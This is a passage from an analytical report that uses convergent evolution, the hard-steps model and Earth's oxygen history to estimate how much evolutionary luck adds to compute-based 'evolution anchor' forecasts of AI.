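This evidence leaves fewer stages at which evolution could have needed extreme luck. Suppose you put the chance that it needed such luck at 30%, divided equally between the period before nervous systems, the period from the first nervous systems to animals like crows, and the step from such animals to humans. If convergent evolution rules out extreme luck in the middle period, the total falls from 30% to about 22%. The chance of extreme luck after the first nervous systems, which matters most to Cotra's count, falls from 20% to about 11%.

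### How independent were these brains?

The evidence is weaker if birds and mammals inherited the important parts of their brains from the same ancestor. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how neuroscientists argued about this for decades. Mammals think with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, while birds have clusters of neurons with no obvious order. The two are wired similarly, and in 1969 Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this wiring from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

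Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 support separate evolution for at least some circuits. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked neurons as they formed in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. But this circuit develops differently in these animals. In the bird structure that most resembles the neocortex, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them. The bird and mouse circuits also start in different regions of the embryo.

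*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. But outside the regions related to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, birds' excitatory neurons have diverged. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop.

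Together, these results suggest that birds and mammals independently evolved similar circuits, using some inherited components. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied sensory circuits, so their work is only indirect evidence about planning or tool use. Another review, *Conscious birds*, reports that birds have cortex-like layers and columns, but only in sensory areas.

According to the University of Oxford's *Ancient genome duplications laid the foundations of complex brains* (2026), many of the main families of brain cells in vertebrates arose after an ancestor's entire genome doubled about 520 million years ago. If complex brains need a rare accident like that one, then birds, elephants and humans all inherited the results of the same accident.

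Octopuses are a better test than birds of whether intelligence was a fluke, even though they are less like us, because their line separated from ours earlier. They may also have become clever for different reasons. LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) summarises a study that linked large brains in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish to demanding environments. The study found no link with social life, a popular explanation for large brains in mammals and birds. If several different pressures can produce large brains, their evolution is less likely to depend on one rare set of circumstances.

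### Where great luck could still be hiding

Shulman lists three possible explanations for the existence of clever animals such as crows and chimpanzees. First, human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple worm. Second, the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, which would explain why we are here. Third, the step from these animals to humans may be very hard.

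Eyes show how luck in a distant ancestor could go unnoticed. Human, octopus and fly eyes all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which they inherited from a common ancestor, a worm. Someone who looked only at the eyes' very different structures might conclude that eyes are easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that intelligence might depend on some equally obscure feature of that worm, perhaps one that took extraordinary luck to evolve. They also say that nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons themselves may have required such luck. They consider this somewhat more worrying for AI than luck with the Earth's geology or orbit, because models of neurons might leave out something important.

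Elephants and crows could also owe their brains to a more recent accident. Some older fossil data suggest that the maximum brain size relative to body size stopped increasing during the age of the dinosaurs and started again only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs were preventing cleverer animals from evolving, their extinction helped birds and mammals at the same time, so the two groups' success wouldn't be independent. Octopuses are harder to explain this way because conditions in the sea were different.

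The gap between clever animals and people is the hardest to assess. Octopuses and crows might have brains that work well for their own lives but could never evolve into something like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't carry over to much else. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and criticises the popular idea that different animals converged on the same general-purpose intelligence, each with a "cognitive" brain region that works much like an onboard computer. If that criticism is right, an octopus's ability to open a jar reflects its arms and senses as well as its problem-solving, and is a poor guide to how easily general intelligence evolves.

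No other line of animals has reached human-level intelligence. Neanderthals came close, but they inherited most of what made them intelligent from ancestors they shared with us. The lack of an independent second case is little evidence either way about how hard the last step is, because other species have not been free to take it. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now dominate the niche of tool-using animal. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second from evolving, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where the step is easy.

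Luck would distort the evolution anchor most if the last step to human intelligence was very hard. A planet where evolution got as far as crows and octopuses and then stopped would already have used about as much neural computation as Earth did, so each failure would add roughly another 10^41 FLOP to the estimate. Evidence from convergent evolution can't rule this out, but humans evolved from our common ancestor with chimpanzees in only a few million years, which gives some reason to doubt that the last step was so hard.

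## What does the timing of evolution on Earth say about its difficulty?

We can't tell from clever animals such as crows and octopuses whether the last step to human intelligence was a fluke, but the timing of evolution on Earth gives us more evidence. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, though it need not have taken most of the time available.

### Carter's coincidence

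In 1983 Carter compared two periods that have no obvious connection. Humans appeared nearly 5 billion years after the Earth formed. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all, which depends on the physics of stars. The two periods differ by a factor of only about two, though they could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable for ever. He considered three answers:

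- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then have appeared when the Earth was young, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay.
- **About the same as the Sun's lifetime.** This would require a coincidence between biology and the physics of stars, which he thought implausible.
- **Much longer than the Sun's lifetime.** Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. On the few where it did evolve, it would have to arrive before the end, and would usually arrive fairly late.

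He chose the third answer, which implies that civilisations like ours are rare. He suggested that the delay comes from one or more "hard steps", which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares them to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

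### Hanson's locks

Robin Hanson argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that if evolution on Earth succeeded against the odds, the hard steps should all have taken similar lengths of time, and a similar length of time should remain before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

His example is a thief who has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, so each takes ten times as long as the one before, on average. The thief succeeds in only about one hour in 10,000. In those successful hours, the average times look like this:

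| Lock | Usual average (hours) | Average in successful hours |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | – | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest locks take the same time, although one is ten times harder than the other. Someone who saw only a recording of a successful hour could tell which locks were easy, but not how hard the others were.

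### Why the steps are evenly spaced

Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T, and evolution has to complete n hard steps in order. Step i has an average waiting time aᵢ, which is much longer than T.

1. Once step i becomes possible, the chance that it happens in any short interval is the length of that interval divided by aᵢ. Because T is so short compared with aᵢ, this chance barely changes over the planet's lifetime.
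2. Every combination of waiting times that fits into T is therefore about equally likely, with a probability density of 1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).
3. To get the total chance of success, multiply this density by the "volume" of all the combinations that fit. For two steps, they form a triangle with area T²/2. For three, they form a pyramid with volume T³/6. For n steps, the volume is Tⁿ/n!.

The result is:

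Chance of completing all n steps ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

With one hard step, doubling the habitable time doubles the chance of success. With six, it multiplies the chance by 64.

The even spacing also follows from the second line. If every way of dividing T into n waits and a remainder is equally likely, all n + 1 pieces have the same average length, T/(n + 1), whatever the values of aᵢ.

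The chance that any particular piece is longer than x is (1 − x/T)ⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, 1.1 billion of which remain, and there were seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is (1 − 1.1/5.5)⁷ = 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The average remainder would be 0.69 billion years, so ours is a little long but unremarkable. With 20 hard steps, the chance of finishing this early would be only about 1%.

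### How many hard steps were there?

Carter originally thought there had been one or two hard steps in the evolution of humans, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for another 5 billion years. Later climate models reduced this to about 1 billion, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. In a 2007 paper, Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with six as perhaps the best fit. The six are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sex, large animals and humans.

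Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, show how rough estimates of the number of hard steps are. They take the Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years. Treating the 1.1 billion years that remain as the average interval between hard steps gives 3.9 steps, while using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5. They settle on six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

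Each calculation relies on a single interval, and single intervals vary a lot. If a thief happened to open the last lock early, you would overestimate the number of locks from the short time that lock took and underestimate it from the time left over.

### A hard step in the last few million years?

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago. Suppose that the last step to human intelligence was hard, and that only an animal much like our common ancestor with chimpanzees could have taken it. With seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a particular hard step takes 7 million years or less is:

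1 − (1 − 0.007/5.5)⁷ ≈ 0.9%

An easy step that usually takes a few million years would fit the dates much better.

But the calculation depends heavily on assuming that only such an ape could have taken the step. If many kinds of large-brained animal could have taken it, the wait began much earlier and happened to end recently. A wait of several hundred million years is about what the model predicts for a hard step. It would also be no surprise that civilisation followed soon afterwards, because no hard steps were left.

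This is in some tension with the evidence from convergent evolution. If animals in many places have been approaching human intelligence for a long time, the last step has been available for a long time, and its recent date is weak evidence of how hard it was. But the dates make it unlikely that two hard steps happened in succession in the last 7 million years.

Ahuja and Schmidt report a stronger argument from Erdil. If all the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, there wasn't enough time for a hard step among them, so the evolution anchor needs no correction for luck. Ahuja and Schmidt put the last hard step at around 300 million years ago, although six evenly spaced steps would be nearly 800 million years apart. The larger problem is that a rerun starting with the first neurons would have to produce apes before it could produce anything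 that evolved in the last 10 million years, so the anchor would still need correcting for any luck in getting that far.

### How hard could the steps have been?

The even spacing of hard steps makes it possible to count them, but also makes it difficult to infer how hard each one was. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate this anyway in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They fixed a list of up to four transitions (the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sex and intelligence) and used the dates to estimate how long each would take on average.

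They started by assuming that they didn't know even the order of magnitude of the average wait, so 10 to 100 million years was as likely as 10 to 100 trillion years. The average waits they allowed ranged from about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide to 10^19 years. They then used the dates of the transitions to update these probabilities, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which every transition happened in time.

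In a version with three transitions, leaving out sex, they initially gave a 27% probability to waits short enough for intelligence to have at least a 1% chance of evolving during the Earth's lifetime. Including the dates lowered this to 0.2%. They then gave a probability of about 94% to waits that would make the chance less than one in 10^12, and 70% to waits that would make it less than one in 10^24.

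Cells with a nucleus appeared about 2 billion years after the first life, which is strong evidence against a short average wait for that step. The dates aren't evidence against a very long average wait, because on the rare planets where a step happens in time, its timing looks the same whether it takes 10^11 or 10^19 years on average.

The most extreme results therefore depend on the longest wait that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. They calculate that with a maximum of 40 billion years for each of three transitions, there would be a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was better than one in ten. They consider that maximum unreasonably low, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. They may be right, but then 10^-24 is a serious possibility because of ignorance about biology, not because of the dates. They also accept that the Self-Indication Assumption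 would largely reverse their conclusion.

Evidence that one of these transitions happened twice independently would be much more useful than more precise dates. Even if cells with a nucleus had appeared 3 billion years ago, the average wait for them could still be more than a trillion years, but a second origin would make such a long wait very unlikely.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he couldn't see what would have delayed it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) think geology easily explains the delay, because the Earth's surface was unsuitable for humans for most of its history.

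Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. Open fires need about 88%, so an industrial civilisation probably needs more oxygen than people do. Humans could therefore have lived reliably on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. Animals and cells with a nucleus need much less oxygen, but probably couldn't have evolved during the first half of Earth's history.

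Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. They describe two ways in which an easy step could look unique:

- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Biologists long treated the origin of the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae as a single event, more than a billion years ago. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them.
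- **Competition from the first success.** The first organisms to take a step may fill the available niches, or change the planet so that nobody else can follow. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, for example, and so destroyed the conditions in which life began.

This explains why a second origin might be missing even if the step was easy. It doesn't show that any second origin occurred, and Mills and colleagues say they haven't refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If oxygen seldom accumulates on planets like ours, the evolution of intelligence would still depend on luck, though in geology rather than biology.

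Carter had already suggested in 2007 that living things caused the rise in oxygen. He thought this perhaps happened after sex led to more varied organisms, with more carbon buried in their remains. On that view, the wait for oxygen was itself a wait for a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which the final two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels had risen and vertebrates had reached land. Shorter waits became more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability to a chance of less than one in 10^12. As before, this result depends on the very long waits that their starting assumptions allowed.

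The even spacing of the steps is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates (life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans) and find that the shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1 to 1.4 billion. They count this in the model's favour, but the model predicts equal gaps only on average. By this report's own calculation from the formulas above, if five hard steps fell within 5.4 billion years, the chance that all six intervals, including the time remaining, lasted at least half a billion years would be only about 2%. The real gaps are more regular than the model would usually produce, perhaps because people chose well-spaced candidates.

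If the wait for oxygen was only a delay, the dates allow for fewer hard steps afterwards. Suppose that the period in which humans could evolve began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years. The chance of finishing this early would be 29% with one hard step in that period, 8% with two and 2% with three. This calculation, which is also original to this report, suggests that there were at most one or two.

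The evolution anchor covers little more than this period, since it starts with the first neurons. A programmer rerunning evolution could also provide oxygen from the beginning, so a delay caused by the environment needn't take any computation.

### Turning luck into compute

Multiplying the total by 1/p, where p is the chance that one rerun succeeds, assumes that each new attempt starts from scratch. The Tⁿ law suggests that letting one rerun continue for longer would take less computation. To raise a small p to nearly 1, the rerun has to last (1/p)^(1/n) times as long. For p = 10^-20, that adds about 20/n orders of magnitude to the total.

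Erdil made this estimate by combining the law with the work of Hanson and colleagues. The table applies the estimate to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. The last column is an original calculation of how much longer the search would have to run for an even chance of success if all the steps were equally hard. Its values are slightly higher because the Tⁿ law overestimates the chance of success when the search is long enough to succeed often.

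| Hard steps (n) | Extra orders of magnitude (20/n) | New total (FLOP) | Extra orders of magnitude for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 5×10^47 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2×10^44 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 | 2.3 |

Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at zero to six orders of magnitude. This raises the upper bound much less than the 20 orders of magnitude for separate reruns would. The total for six steps is close to the top of the range that already results from uncertainty about animal brains.

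The correction is only three or four orders of magnitude if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose instead that five of the six steps take ten times the planet's habitable period on average. For the overall chance to be 10^-20, the sixth must then take more than 10^12 times the habitable period. A longer search would soon complete the first five steps, but the sixth would still take that long, so the correction is about 12 orders of magnitude. This too is an original calculation. We can't tell from the dates which case is closer to the truth, because hard steps are evenly spaced whether or not they are equally hard.

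Only hard steps that come after the first neurons require correcting Cotra's total. If there were six equally hard steps, each would take about 4 trillion years on average. If only the last of them came after the first neurons, a rerun starting from the first neurons would need about 2.7 trillion years for a 50% chance of completing it, or about 4,600 times the 600 million years in Cotra's count. That would raise the total to about 5×10^44 FLOP, slightly more than the table's figure for six steps. If nearly all the luck was in that last step, running the search for longer would be no better than running more searches, because the difficulty would not be spread over several steps.

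### Where the figure of 10^-20 comes from

Hanson and colleagues tried to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Small stars can last for trillions of years, and under the Tⁿ law, a long-lived planet is far more likely than Earth to produce intelligence. The team calculates that more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. From the same puzzle, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead predict that planets around small stars are much less suitable for complex life than they might seem.

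Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that some civilisations expand through space at close to the speed of light and prevent others from arising in the places they reach. A civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before any expanding civilisation reached it. The model estimates how common expanding civilisations are by treating our date as typical of when they begin. Ahuja and Schmidt give its middle estimate as one for every 10^20 planets.

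But 10^-20 is the chance of an expanding civilisation, and the evolution anchor depends on the chance of human-level intelligence. If only one in a million civilisations like ours expands, the chance of intelligence is a million times higher, at 10^-14. With six equally hard steps, the correction would fall from 3.3 orders of magnitude to 2.3.

The opposite error could be far worse. If there are no expanding civilisations, the model can't put a lower limit on p. At the odds in Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, one in 10^1000, even six equally hard steps would add about 167 orders of magnitude to the computation required. Spreading the luck over several steps reduces that computation, but we can't show that the total is feasible without an independent estimate of p.

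### More time, more planets or more animals

Adding planets is an inefficient way to overcome several hard steps because a step completed on one planet doesn't count toward success on another. Having N planets makes success N times as likely, whereas having N times as long on one planet makes it Nⁿ times as likely, where n is the number of hard steps. For six steps, doubling the time raises the chance of success as much as having 64 planets.

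Hanson and colleagues point out that researchers have used the same model for cancer since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, and a person has about 3×10^13 cells. Each cell is like a planet, since a mutation in one doesn't help its neighbours. In the simple model, doubling the number of cells would double the risk, while doubling the number of years would multiply it by at least 64.

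A larger population on one planet can raise the chance of success as much as more time does, according to another original derivation from the same formula. Suppose each individual has the same small chance of making the next step in a given year. Doubling the population then halves every average wait aᵢ. The formula divides by all n of these waits, so the chance of success rises by a factor of 2ⁿ, as it would if the time doubled. Either change also doubles the computation. If this assumption holds, the programmer can choose between a longer simulation and a larger one, which is useful because adding processors is much easier than making each one faster.

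Several things could make a larger population less useful:

- **Isolation.** If the extra animals live on a separate continent and never mix with the others, they are in effect on another planet. Each successful step has to spread through the whole population before the next one can benefit. This needn't take long, because a useful gene can keep multiplying, and doubling the population adds only about one more doubling to its spread.
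- **The wrong animals.** Only individuals that have inherited all the previous steps can take the next one. If the next step needs an ape, adding more of Cotra's nematodes doesn't make it happen sooner.
- **Harmful stages on the way.** If a step requires an intermediate change that does harm, chance can sometimes make that change common in a small population but rarely in a large one. Extra individuals may then help much less than the formula suggests.

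Whenever one simulated planet completed a hard step, a programmer could also copy its organisms to all the others. N planets would then behave like one planet with N times the population, and the chance of success would rise by a factor of up to Nⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps, instead of N. The programmer would have to recognise a hard step when it happened, which might be difficult if its benefits didn't appear until hundreds of millions of simulated years later.
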